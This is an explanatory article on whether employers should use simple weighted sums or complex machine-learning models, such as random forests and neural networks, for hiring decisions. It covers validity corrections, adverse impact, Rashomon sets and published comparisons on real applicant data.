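# Simple or complex models in high-stakes selection: weighing interpretability against validity

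## The choice and the terms needed to judge it

Personnel selection is how an organisation decides whom to hire or promote. Large organisations usually base part of that decision on scores. A selection tool is any test, questionnaire, interview score or algorithm used in the decision. The U.S. Department of Labor's guide for employers uses an equally broad definition, which covers any procedure that measures a person's job-related qualifications or interests. Universities use scores similarly to admit students, and courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

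Each of these bodies has to combine several pieces of information about a person into one score. For example, a call-centre firm might have 800 employees who, when they applied, took a reasoning test, sat a structured interview (every candidate gets the same questions, and interviewers mark the answers on a fixed scale) and filled in a conscientiousness questionnaire. It might also have a supervisor's rating of each employee after a year's work. From these records it can fit a weighted sum to predict the rating, say 0.5 × reasoning + 0.3 × interview + 0.2 × conscientiousness, with every score expressed in standard deviations from the average. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average in reasoning, average at interview and half a standard deviation below average in conscientiousness scores 0.5 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.4. Anyone can check this sum by hand and ask why reasoning counts for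 more than twice as much as conscientiousness.

The firm can instead fit a random forest. A computer grows several hundred branching flow charts from the same records, and the average of their outputs is the score. Each step is simple, but there are far too many for a person to follow. Suppose the forest predicts the ratings a little better. Whether the firm should use it depends on the size of that improvement and on what the firm loses when nobody can follow the calculation.

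Applied psychologists have worked on the prediction half of this problem for more than a century. *Psychology Meets Machine Learning* (Liem, Langer and colleagues, 2018) traces it back to 1917, when G. Stanley Hall called matching people to jobs the "Supreme Problem". For most of the time since, psychologists used tests scored by adding up points for each answer, perhaps with a weight for each part. The U.S. Employment Service ran over 700 validity studies of one such test, the General Aptitude Test Battery. Machine learning appeared late in the published research. The earliest example that Campion and Campion (2023) give in *Machine learning applications to personnel selection* is a 2016 study of scoring candidates' essays. Studies of biographical questionnaires and work histories followed in 2018 and 2019. Employers had started using machine learning sooner, and Campion and Campion's article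 introduces a special issue meant to draw out what organisations were already doing. The call for papers brought in 44 submissions.

### From equal weights to language models

The simplest way to combine scores is to put them on a common scale and add them up with equal weights. This needs no performance data, so there are no weights to fit wrongly. Ordinary regression uses performance data to choose the weights that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings. Campion and Campion count regression as machine learning whenever an organisation keeps the weights and applies them to new applicants, so a buyer can learn very little from the label "machine learning" about whether a tool is readable. Elastic net is regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty pulls weights towards zero and drops some predictors altogether, but the result is still a weighted sum.

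A decision tree instead splits people on one score at a time (is the reasoning score above average? if so, is the interview score above 3?) and predicts that each person will get the average rating of their final group. Trees can therefore pick up interactions, where one score matters only among people who are high or low on another. A small tree may be the easiest model to read, but accurate trees are often large. Fokkema, Iliescu and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Prediction in Psychological Assessment*, used a questionnaire on vocational interests to predict which of 55,593 graduates had majored in psychology. Their best single tree was seven questions deep, with 128 final groups. Trees are also unstable, in that a small change in the data can produce a quite different tree.

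Random forests and boosting make use of that instability. A random forest draws many random samples from the records and grows a large tree on each, with every split choosing from only a few randomly selected predictors. The trees therefore differ, and averaging their predictions partly cancels their errors. Boosting grows small trees one after another, each concentrating on the people the earlier trees predicted badly. In the psychology-major data each method used more than 500 trees, and Fokkema and colleagues consider such an ensemble impossible for a human to grasp. They also tried a compromise that extracts if-then rules from the boosted trees and keeps only those with a nonzero weight in a penalised regression, which left 48 rules.

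Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums, applying a nonlinear function to the result of each layer before passing it to the next. They vary widely in size. Leitner and Arendasy, in *Comparing machine learning and artificial neural network models in psychological research*, fitted a network with a single hidden layer to data on 4,155 applicants from a university entrance examination, alongside a tree, a forest and a logistic regression (the form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes). Networks that process language have many layers and up to billions of weights, and the large language models used as scorers are among the largest. An employer gives the model an interview transcript and a marking guide, and it returns a number. The employer may not fit any weights, because the developer has already set them, mostly using text unrelated to the job.

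Complexity in this sense is only a rough guide to whether a model is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow its calculation from inputs to score. That depends on the model's size as well as its type. An elastic net over 400 questionnaire items is a simple weighted sum, but it has too many terms for anyone to hold in their head.

### Measuring validity

In psychology, validity is broader than accuracy. Liem and colleagues describe it as the degree to which research and theory support a given interpretation of scores, so a test's validity depends on what people use it for. When researchers report validity as a number, it is normally the correlation between the score and the criterion, the outcome the tool should predict, such as supervisor ratings, turnover or grades.

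A correlation is easy to work out by hand. Suppose five employees scored 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 on a test, and their supervisors rated them 3, 2, 4, 1 and 5. The test scores differ from their average by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the ratings differ from theirs by 0, −1, 1, −2 and 2. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the results gives 0 + 10 + 0 − 20 + 40 = 30. Dividing that by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together, √(1,000 × 10) = 100, gives a correlation of .30, on a scale from −1 to 1. This is an ordinary figure for this field, though it looks weak, and here one badly rated high scorer is enough to produce it. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .30 means that about 60 in 100 people from the top half of the test end up in the top half of the ratings, against 40 in 100 from the bottom half. Some studies instead report the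 square of the correlation, here .09, which is the share of variance in the ratings that the test score accounts for. For yes-or-no outcomes, many report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a random success above a random failure. An AUC of .5 is no better than chance.

The criterion a model is trained to predict matters as much as how accurately the model predicts it. Employers often train models on recruiters' past decisions or interviewers' marks, because those are the data they have. A model that closely reproduces these judgments can save recruiters time, but it may not predict who does the job well. Campion and Campion urge developers to put predicting job performance first.

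The correlation also depends on whether it is calculated for the people used to fit the model or for new people. Suppose the call-centre firm grows a tree until each of its 800 employees has a final group to themselves. The tree's predictions correlate 1.0 with the ratings, but it has only stored those ratings, including their errors, and will do poorly on next year's hires. Statisticians call this overfitting, and more flexible models are more prone to it. Fokkema and colleagues fitted seven methods to 41,694 of their respondents and tested them on the remaining 13,899. Accuracy fell least from the first group to the second for the regression-based methods, and more for the single tree, the forest, the boosted trees and a method that predicts from a person's nearest neighbours in the data.

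A firm with 800 records cannot so easily set aside a quarter of them for testing, so the usual solution is cross-validation. The firm divides its employees into ten groups of 80, fits the model on nine groups, predicts the ratings of the tenth, and repeats until every employee has a prediction from a model that never used their data. It then correlates those predictions with the ratings. Fokkema and colleagues note that specialists in psychological assessment have discussed the idea since 1931, though it has become common only recently. Cross-validation fails if the firm tries thirty models and reports only the best result, because the test data have helped to choose the model. The firm then needs a fresh set of people for the final check.

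The result is out-of-sample validity, measured on people whose data did not go into the model. Only this kind of validity bears on the firm's choice, because the firm will use the model only on such people. The validity gain of a complex model is its out-of-sample validity minus that of the best simple model on the same data. The comparison has to be with the best simple model because a random forest can beat a carelessly fitted regression and still lose to a well-tuned elastic net. Even a properly measured out-of-sample figure can be too high, because the held-out employees come from the same firm and the same years as the rest. Fokkema and colleagues warn that changes in the population, measurement error and the cost of collecting data may outweigh an apparent gain from a controlled study.

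Often no model predicts clearly better than the others. When Fokkema and colleagues used only the six summary scores from their questionnaire, the seven methods did not differ significantly on the test group. Statisticians call the collection of models that predict almost as well as the best one a Rashomon set. If the set contains a readable model, the employer can choose it and lose almost no predictive accuracy.

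### Why published validities are low, and why they disagree

Supervisor ratings are a noisy measure of job performance. Two supervisors who rate the same employee agree only in part, and no test can predict the noise. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) puts the correlation between raters, which is the measure of reliability, at .68 for nonmanagerial jobs; earlier work commonly used .60 or .52. To correct for the noise, researchers divide the observed validity by the square root of the reliability. An observed validity of .24 becomes .33 with a reliability of .52, .31 with .60, and .29 with .68.

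The other difficulty is that only hired people have ratings. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, their scores bunch together and so correlate less with the ratings. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, calculate that in this case the standard deviation of scores falls to .60 of its value among all applicants. To correct for this, researchers would raise the observed validity by 67%.

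Sackett and colleagues accept that arithmetic but object to where their field had applied it. In many validation studies, researchers give the test to current employees, whom the firm hired by some other method. Hiring then narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that the old method correlates with the new test. If that correlation is .50 or less and the firm hires more than one applicant in ten, the employees' standard deviation is at least .90 of the applicants', so the proper correction is below about 10%. Yet earlier reviewers had taken large corrections from studies of applicants and applied them to all studies. In *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the field's American professional body, describes this as the practice under dispute.

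Statistical corrections account for much of the best-known figure in the field, the validity of cognitive ability tests. The mean observed validity in one large set of government studies was .28. Correcting for noisy ratings raised it to .36, and correcting for a narrow range of scores raised it to .51, the figure textbooks repeated for two decades. Sackett and colleagues used a wider set of studies, kept only the first correction, and estimated .31, from an observed mean of .24. In their estimates, structured interviews moved into first place among selection methods, at .42 (observed: .32).

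So the same test on the same people can have a validity of .28, .36 or .51, depending on the corrections applied. Any comparison between a simple and a complex model therefore has to apply the same corrections to both. A vendor that compared its model's corrected .40 with a cognitive test's uncorrected .28, both from the same employees, could advertise a gain of .12. The gain is .04 if both figures are corrected for noise and .03 if neither is corrected.

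### Opaque for two reasons

A model is opaque when people cannot follow its calculation, either because it is too complex or because it is secret. Liem and colleagues mention both causes, noting that the internal workings of deep neural networks are hard for anyone to interpret and that the workings of commercial hiring products may be a business secret. If a secret model is simple, such as a sum of six numbers, disclosing it to the employer, an auditor or a court lets them follow the calculation. Disclosing a complex model produces a very large file of numbers, so a deep neural network remains opaque even when its developer has published every weight. Many products could be opaque in both ways, and a vendor that cites the complexity of its model may also be protecting a secret.

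When a model is too complex to understand directly, developers offer post hoc explanations of its output, which a second method produces after the model is built. One such method shuffles the values of a single predictor among people and records how far the model's accuracy falls. SHAP, a widely used technique, divides each prediction into a contribution from every input. Fokkema and colleagues are sceptical of these explanations because different ways of ranking the predictors can give different answers, especially when the predictors correlate with one another, as test scores usually do. They add that nobody can measure how accurate an explanation is, and that the explaining method is itself a black box to most of its users. Campion and Campion are more hopeful. They hold that someone who knows how each input relates to the outcome, and who probes the model's output, can reach a "fairly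 precise understanding" of what the algorithm does. This disagreement does not arise with an interpretable model such as a weighted sum, because its formula shows how each score is calculated.

### Adverse impact, predictive bias and measurement bias

People use the word "bias" for several things that need different evidence. Adverse impact concerns only outcomes. It means that one protected group has a markedly lower selection rate than another. The usual American threshold for the ratio of the two rates is .80, or four-fifths. Suppose 80 men and 60 women apply, and the firm selects 40 of the men (50%) and 21 of the women (35%). The ratio is 35 ÷ 50 = .70, which is below the threshold. Selecting three more women would have raised it to exactly .80, so a few decisions can change the ratio considerably when groups are small.

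The threshold comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, is moving to rescind them. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action for November 2026, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal went to the White House for review. The ratio will remain a useful calculation whatever its legal standing.

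Even a small gap in average scores can produce adverse impact. Sackett and colleagues report a gap between Black and white test-takers of .79 standard deviations on cognitive ability tests and .23 on structured interviews. If scores follow a bell curve and a firm takes the top fifth of white applicants, the same cut-off admits about 5% of Black applicants on the cognitive test and about 14% on the interview. The ratios of Black to white selection rates are roughly .26 and .71. Both fall short of four-fifths, but the interview comes much closer, and in the revised figures it also has the higher validity. The interview would be a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another selection procedure that serves the employer's purpose with less adverse impact.

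A tool has predictive bias when its scores systematically over- or underpredict the criterion for members of a group. If a model predicts an average rating of 3.5 for both older and younger hires, but the older hires average 3.8, the model underpredicts for older hires. The standard test goes back to T. A. Cleary's 1968 study of college grades, cited in SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018). A tool can have adverse impact without predictive bias if the groups differ on the criterion by as much as their scores imply.

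Measurement bias occurs when groups' scores differ because of something other than the attribute the tool is supposed to measure. For example, an arithmetic test for warehouse staff that puts its sums in long English sentences will understate the arithmetic ability of people who learned English late. A check for predictive bias can miss this. Those people should do better on the job than their scores suggest, but the check relies on supervisors' ratings. If the supervisors also mark them down for their English, the predictions will match the ratings and the check will find no bias.

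## Theory and simulation: when a complex model predicts better

The call-centre firm's random forest can beat a well-estimated weighted sum only if ratings depend on test scores in a way that a weighted sum cannot represent. A weighted sum gives every extra point on a test the same value, whatever the agent's other scores. The true relationship might be curved. For example, conscientiousness might raise an agent's rating up to a point and then lower it, because the most careful agents spend too long on each call. Scores might also interact, so that interview skill matters a great deal among agents with strong reasoning and hardly at all among the rest. A forest or a neural network can represent both patterns, but it needs more data.

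### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide the average squared error of a model's predictions for new people into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

If the firm could draw many samples of 800 employees and refit its model to each, the predictions would differ from sample to sample. Variance is the size of those differences. Bias is the gap between the true relation and the average of the fitted models. Noise is the part of the ratings unrelated to the scores, and no model can remove it. Rigid models tend to have high bias and low variance, and flexible models the reverse.

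Suppose that ratings rise in a straight line with reasoning scores, that the true validity is .30, and that scores follow a bell curve. Instead of fitting a line, the firm sorts its 800 employees into equal groups by reasoning score, much as a tree would, and predicts that each new hire will get their group's average rating. With four groups of 200, the predictions ignore score differences within each group and so lose about 14% of the variance that the score could explain, but each average is steady because it rests on 200 ratings. The out-of-sample validity is .27. With 128 groups, almost none of that variance is lost, but each average rests on only about six ratings. The typical error in such an average is .38 of a standard deviation, while the real differences that the firm wants to predict have a standard deviation of only .30, so the validity falls to .19.

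A straight line fitted to the same 800 people reaches a validity of .30, because it has the right shape and only one slope to estimate. With 80,000 employees, the 128 groups would also reach .30, but they would not beat the line because the relationship in this example is linear. If ratings peaked at average reasoning and fell on both sides, the line would have a validity near zero however many employees the firm had, and even the four groups would do better.

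Developers can also deliberately accept a little bias to reduce variance. Ridge regression, as Campion and Campion describe it, shrinks extreme weights. The weights are then slightly wrong on average, but they change less from sample to sample and often predict better for new people. The elastic net does the same. Too much shrinkage hurts prediction because the model misses real patterns.

### Scales and single questions

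Many selection systems combine a few scales, each a total over many questions, such as a conscientiousness score from 20 questions. Scale developers have already done much of what a flexible model might otherwise do, by dropping questions that did not fit and coding the rest so that a higher score should mean a better employee.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), explained why this coding matters. He called predictors "conditionally monotone" when higher values on each go with higher values on the criterion, whatever the values of the others. A weighted sum of such predictors works well even if the true relation is not a weighted sum. His most extreme example was a laboratory study by Yntema and Torgerson, who gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i was its size, j its eccentricity and k its greyness. This formula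 consists entirely of interactions, yet adding up the three features with equal weights produced a score that correlated .97 with the true value. A flexible model could have found the exact formula, but that would have raised the correlation by at most .03.

A complex model has more to find in answers to single questions than in scale totals. A total usually gives every question the same weight, though one question about keeping appointments may predict turnover better than the other 19 put together. Some questions may also predict only when the answers are extreme, or only in combination with other questions. But the number of possible pairs rises from 28 among eight scales to 79,800 among 400 questions, and the risk of overfitting rises with it. With 800 employees, the firm would have two people for each question weight it had to estimate, before it considered any pairs.

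Scoring by question also makes it less certain what the tool measures. Campion and Campion point out that the evidence for what a scale measures applies to its total score. If a model gives each question its own weight or curve, the firm can no longer assume that the result measures conscientiousness, even if the model uses every question on the scale.

### Why equal weights do so well

Dawes mainly asked whether formulas beat expert judgment, and he found that they did. He also compared regression with equal weights, which only require deciding which direction is favourable for each predictor. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome in three of the data sets he reviewed.

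| Outcome | People per predictor | Judges | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 scores) | 78 | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students (90 students, 10 predictors) | 9 | .33 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students (111 students, 3 predictors) | 37 | .19 | .48 | .38 |

Regression clearly beat equal weights only on the patients, where it had by far the most data. On the faculty ratings, the weights came from half the students, or about 18 per predictor. When regression was fitted to all 111 students, its predictions correlated .54 with the ratings of those same students, so most of its apparent advantage over equal weights was overfitting. Dawes concluded that a firm needs 15 or 20 people per predictor before regression weights predict better than equal weights for new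 people. The figure for judges in the last row is weak evidence, because it covers only the 23 students whom the admissions committee had rated on the same scale.

Equal weights do well because the accuracy of a weighted sum barely changes near its best weights. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum". If X and Y are uncorrelated predictors, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate .80, even though they weight the predictors in opposite ways. If X and Y correlate .50, as related tests may, the sums correlate .93.

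The call-centre firm can calculate how much validity it would lose by using equal weights. Suppose the best weights for reasoning, interview and conscientiousness are .5, .3 and .2, and each pair of scores correlates .30. The equal-weight sum then correlates .97 with the best-weighted sum, so it has 97% of that sum's validity. If the best-weighted sum had a validity of .45, the equal-weight sum would have a validity of about .44. Estimating the weights from too few people could easily reduce validity by more than .01.

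This argument depends on predictors that have been chosen sensibly and scored in the right direction. The flat maximum is also less reliable when predictors correlate negatively. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan argued that the skill lies in knowing which variables to look at and then how to add. Equal weights are therefore a poor way to combine 400 questions, many of which may be irrelevant.

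### The simulation by Landers and colleagues

In *A simulation of the impacts of machine learning*, Landers, Auer and colleagues (2023) examined when modern machine learning beats ordinary regression in the common case of predicting job performance from a set of validated tests. They simulated scores for 1.2 billion participants in validation studies, in which an organisation checks test scores against performance, across 31,752 combinations of design and scoring decisions. They compared the methods on out-of-sample validity, adverse impact and how many predictors each method dropped.

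When the inputs were scale scores, machine learning predicted better on average only if the study had fewer than about three people per scale. For a battery of eight scales, that means fewer than about 24 employees, and a firm that small would rarely fit a model. The call-centre firm, with 800 employees and three scores, has about 267 people per score. The choice of algorithm, the number of predictors and the share of applicants hired also affected the results. Campion and Campion take this variation as a reason to try several methods, because a particular organisation can see a worthwhile gain even when the average gain is small.

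Landers and colleagues' threshold of three people per scale applies to machine learning compared with regression, while Dawes's 15 to 20 applies to regression compared with equal weights. A firm with 60 employees and eight scales has 7.5 people per scale. By these two rules, machine learning would not beat regression on average and regression would not beat equal weights, so the firm should add up the scores.

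The most consistent benefit of machine learning in the simulation was that it dropped predictors. Ordinary regression gives every test some weight, even one that adds nothing. A method such as the elastic net can set that weight to zero, so the employer can stop giving the test. This shortens the assessment for applicants and makes the model simpler and easier to read.

With question-level scoring, by contrast, several machine learning methods predicted consistently better than regression, especially the elastic net and the random forest. Campion and Campion put the threshold here at about 14 people per question. For a 100-question questionnaire, machine learning would keep its advantage until the firm had data on about 1,400 employees, which is more than many validation studies include.

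But this advantage is over ordinary regression, which predicts poorly when it has many weights to estimate from few people. The elastic net improves on ordinary regression by controlling variance, without modeling curves or interactions, and the forest's advantage may come only from controlling variance too. The forest would offer a validity gain only if it also predicted better than the elastic net.

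A simulation contains only the curves and interactions that its designers put into it. Researchers often generate test scores from a table of correlations, which records only straight-line relations between pairs of variables. If a forest predicts better on such data, it must be because it handles noise better, since there are no curves to find. Such a simulation can show how much data each method needs, but not whether performance in real call centres rises and then falls with conscientiousness. It leaves out complications of real firms, such as supervisors who apply different standards or a labour market that changes after the firm has built its model. The averages also depend on which 31,752 combinations the researchers chose, and real employers are not spread evenly across them.

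Landers and colleagues conclude that machine learning offers little benefit for combining scores from validated tests. They expect its value to come from using individual questions to infer several traits at once, and from analysing text, audio, video and records of behaviour.

### The Rashomon set, with an example

The simulation gives averages across many designs, but a firm with one data set needs to know whether a simple model exists that does almost as well as its forest. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models in a chosen class whose error on the data is at most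 the error of the best model plus a chosen tolerance θ.

Suppose the call-centre firm wants to predict which hires will stay a year. It has three yes-or-no facts about each of 200 past hires, and these facts divide the hires into eight groups of 25.

| Reasoning above average | Good interview | Experience | Stayed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 8 | 17 |
| No | No | Yes | 11 | 14 |
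| No | Yes | No | 12 | 13 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 15 | 10 |
| Yes | No | No | 13 | 12 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 16 | 9 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17 | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 | 5 |

A model here is any rule that predicts "stay" or "leave" for each group, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. The best one predicts whatever most people in each group did, and it is right about 125 of the 200 hires (62.5%). It predicts that a hire will stay if their reasoning is above average or if they have both a good interview and experience. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the Rashomon set includes every model that is right about at least 115 hires. There are 27 such models, about a tenth of the total.

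Two of the 27 near-best models are very simple. One predicts that a hire will stay if at least two of the three facts are favourable, which is an equal-weight sum with a cut-off, and it is correct for 124 of the 200 hires. The other uses only reasoning and is correct for 120. Their predictions differ for 50 hires, so the choice among near-best models can change who gets a job, which is why lawyers take an interest in the Rashomon set.

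Now suppose the outcomes were much more predictable, with each group splitting 23 to 2 in the same direction as before. The best model would be right about 184 people. Changing its prediction for any one group would reduce the number of correct predictions by 21, lowering accuracy by 10.5 points, so the Rashomon set would contain only the best model. If that model were complicated, no simple model could replace it.

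### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Semenova and colleagues formalized the example's intuition in a theorem. Suppose 1% of a complex class of 100,000 models are near-best, and simple models are drawn from the class at random. Each draw has a 99% chance of missing the near-best models, so the chance that 526 draws all miss is about .99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. In that case, they show, an employer who considered only those 526 simple models would have a 99% probability of finding one whose error was close to the best in the whole class. The employer would need 104 simple models if 5% of the class were near-best, and 5,156 if only 0.1% were.

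They acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models at random. The random draw represents the idea that simple models are spread fairly evenly among the complex ones. Their more realistic theorem instead requires that every near-best complex model have a simple model that makes similar predictions, and that a small change in a model's predictions cause only a small change in its measured error. The theorem about random draws also depends on which models are near-best for the whole population, which an employer cannot check in advance because it sees only a sample.

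They therefore looked at 38 public data sets, most with 15 to 25 predictors, and fitted five methods to each, from logistic regression and a single tree up to forests and boosted trees. To estimate what fraction of models were near-best, they sampled 250,000 trees for each division of the data. Even a "large" fraction was only around 10⁻³⁷ percent, because there are so many possible trees. Wherever the fraction was large, the five methods performed within about five points of one another, but they sometimes also performed alike when it was small. If several different methods perform alike, an employer therefore has good reason to look for a simple model, though one may not exist.

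They attribute this pattern, seen in so many real data sets, to noise. Suppose one model misclassifies 10% of people and another 14%, and clerks then record a random fifth of the outcomes wrongly. The first model now appears wrong 26% of the time and the second 28.4%. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2.4, so more models fall within a fixed tolerance of the best one.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that noisy outcomes lead analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so a flexible model does worse on new people than on the people used to fit it. An analyst who cross-validates sees this and chooses simpler models, such as shallower trees. A larger fraction of these models are near-best, and with so many good ones, some may be simpler still.

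They tested the steps separately. When they added noise to four real data sets, cross-validation favoured shallower trees. Across 19 data sets, the fraction of models that were near-best fell as the models became more complex. When they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes at random in 12 data sets, the number of near-best trees rose on average. They note that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on these experiments, and that they studied mainly yes-or-no outcomes. Supervisors usually give ratings on a scale.

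Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, so job performance ratings are noisy. *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do* examines a proposal that tests could never explain more than about 30% of the variance in ratings, and argues that measuring tests against such a ceiling overstates how well they predict. If the true ceiling were near 30%, no model, simple or complex, could explain most of the variation in ratings.

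The tolerance is the weak point in applying this theory to hiring. Semenova and colleagues counted models within five percentage points of the best as near-best, which is reasonable for showing a general pattern. But an employer that hires thousands of people a year may care about a difference of two points, and a simple model inside the Rashomon set could still be that much worse than the best. Under the theory, a simple model is likely to come close to the best, but the employer still has to measure how close.

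### Where no simple model comes close

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who worked on both studies, has drawn the strongest conclusions from them. In a 2018 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she wrote that in her work in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance she had not yet met a high-stakes problem that needed a completely opaque model. In one project, which predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the simple models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved accuracy by more than any change of algorithm. A firm would gain in the same way if it discovered from its model's weights that one office had entered test scores in the wrong column.

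Her claim depends on what counts as simple. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman believed accuracy required complexity because he compared forests only with plain linear models and with trees grown by his own 1984 method. That method picks each split in turn without checking whether the whole tree is the best one of its size. Newer algorithms search directly for the best small tree and often find a much better one. Plain linear models can also be too simple. The risk that a released prisoner will reoffend falls with age and then levels off, and a single weight on age can't represent that pattern. An additive model can, because it adds up one curve for each predictor, and a person can still read every curve from a chart. So if a forest beats a weighted sum, the next model to try is an additive model or a well-optimised small tree.

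In some problems that will not help. In the 2019 experiments, the five methods differed widely on some data sets with few near-best models, so the choice of method mattered a great deal. Rudin makes a general exception for problems in which the inputs almost completely determine the answer. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the outcome has almost no noise and the Rashomon argument gives no reason to expect a simple model. This is why very large neural networks dominate image and language tasks.

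Selection involves problems of both kinds, sometimes with the same data. A trained interviewer's mark for an answer depends largely on what the candidate said, so a language model that reads the transcript may reproduce the mark far better than any short formula could. The candidate's performance a year later also depends on their manager, their health and the work they get, none of which is in the transcript. A complex model could therefore have a large advantage in copying interviewers' marks and a much smaller one in predicting job performance.

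## Comparisons on real applicants and employees

Several research teams have fitted simple and complex models to data on the same people and then tested both on other people. The data are structured, with a row for each person and a column for each test score, questionnaire answer or personnel record. Few of the studies are ideal for an employer. Some predict health, misconduct or a university major instead of job performance, and two rely on internet volunteers. The studies still give a fair idea of how much curves and interactions matter in the kinds of questionnaire employers use.

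### Test and questionnaire scales

The fullest figures for scales come from a doctoral dissertation, *Comparing the Validity & Fairness of Machine Learning to Regression* (Epistola, 2022). Epistola predicted misconduct among 2,026 cadets at the U.S. Army, Navy and Air Force academies, using questionnaire scales for traits such as entitlement and competitiveness, plus whether the cadet had held a formal leadership post. Misconduct was measured by how often cadets admitted to acts such as skipping required events or making fun of someone's personal life. Epistola fitted seven methods to three-quarters of the cadets and tested them on the rest. Ordinary regression and three penalised versions of it each reached a validity of .46, compared with .45 for boosted trees, .41 for the random forest and .34 for a single decision tree.

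In a second analysis, Epistola gave every method more predictors, including each cadet's academy and answers to single questions about loyalty to fellow cadets. Validity rose to .53 for both regression and boosted trees, and to .51 for the forest. The extra predictors raised validity by more than any switch from regression to a complex method did in either analysis.

Epistola's significance tests overstate the sample sizes. The first analysis combines four held-out quarters of the same cadets to get 2,023 test cases, so many cadets are counted more than once. The forest's deficit of .05 is therefore less certain than it looks, but neither analysis suggests that the forest has an advantage.

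A third analysis predicted the performance ratings of 311 employees. The single tree did best, at .71, while the other six methods scored in the .60s. However, the records simulate a personnel file for teaching purposes, and Epistola had only 75 held-out cases, so employers can learn almost nothing from the result.

Epistola also describes a 2020 study by Allen and colleagues of 208 people at a U.S. telecommunications company. Ordinary regression generally predicted their job performance better than ridge regression or a random forest. Epistola attributes this to the small sample, because flexible methods tend to overfit when they have fewer than 1,000 cases. That may be right, but regression also did at least as well as the alternatives with 2,026 cadets.

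Leitner and Arendasy tried to predict which of 4,155 university applicants in health sciences won a place. They trained four models on 80% of the applicants and tested them on the other 831. Logistic regression classified 97.3% correctly, ten applicants more than the random forest (96.1%). The neural network classified 93.3% correctly and the single tree 92.6%.

The AUC figures put the models in the same order (.99, .98, .87 and .80), but the .80 can't be right if it describes the same predictions as the 92.6% accuracy. About half the applicants were admitted, so a model that classifies 92.6% of them correctly must rank at least 85% of the pairs of admitted and rejected applicants in the right order. That means an AUC of at least .85, so the accuracy percentages are safer to rely on.

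The criterion limits this study more. The models predict admission, which the university decided by its official criteria, and the predictors include applicants' scores in the university's own examination. If the university adds up the parts of the examination and admits the applicants with the highest totals, a weighted sum is the true rule and a forest can only approximate it. Logistic regression recovered the admission decision very well, but the comparison does not show which applicants would do well in the degree.

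A much larger sample gave a similar result for scales. Fokkema and colleagues compared seven methods on six interest scores and found little difference between the methods. One was an additive model, which barely improved on logistic regression even though five of its six curves were clearly bent.

Similar bends occur in job performance. Temple University's *Revisiting the Nature and Strength of the Personality Job Performance Relations* summarises work by In-Sue Oh and colleagues on how the five broad personality traits relate to performance. Nonlinear methods predicted performance slightly better than linear ones, particularly when they used facets, the narrower traits that make up each broad one. Conscientiousness was the strongest predictor, and its benefit levelled off at very high scores.

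A straight line loses little validity when the true relationship levels off. Suppose performance rises steadily with conscientiousness until one standard deviation above average, then stays flat for the top 16% of people. The straight line would correlate .97 with the true curve, so if the curve had a validity of .30, the line would have a validity of .29. However, the line gives too much credit to people with extreme scores, who could then outrank candidates with better interviews. An additive model would fix this and remain interpretable.

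### Single questions

Employers can also skip the scale totals and give each question its own weight. Speer, Christiansen and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement specificity with modern methods*, tried this with 1,043 serving police officers who had completed a detailed personality questionnaire and been rated on job performance. They scored the questionnaire as broad dimensions, as facets and as single questions, and combined the scores using equal weights, ordinary regression and the elastic net. They repeated the comparison with samples of 100 to 800 officers.

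Fitted weights predicted better than equal weights at every level. For dimensions and facets, regression and the elastic net hardly differed once the sample reached 200. The elastic net applied to single questions had the highest validity. It worked best when it behaved much like ridge regression, which drops no question. Using the whole questionnaire was no better than using only the questions about traits relevant to police work, so a department could ask fewer questions without losing validity. All three ways of combining scores are weighted sums without curves or interactions, so the improvement came from finer scoring.

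Elleman, McDougald and colleagues included a random forest in *That Takes the BISCUIT*. They used answers from 78,828 people to 135 personality questions on a public website. They trained on three-quarters of the sample to predict five self-reported outcomes: education, general health, body mass index, sleep quality and smoking. In the remaining quarter, the elastic net's predictions correlated with people's answers at between .33 (smoking) and .51 (education).

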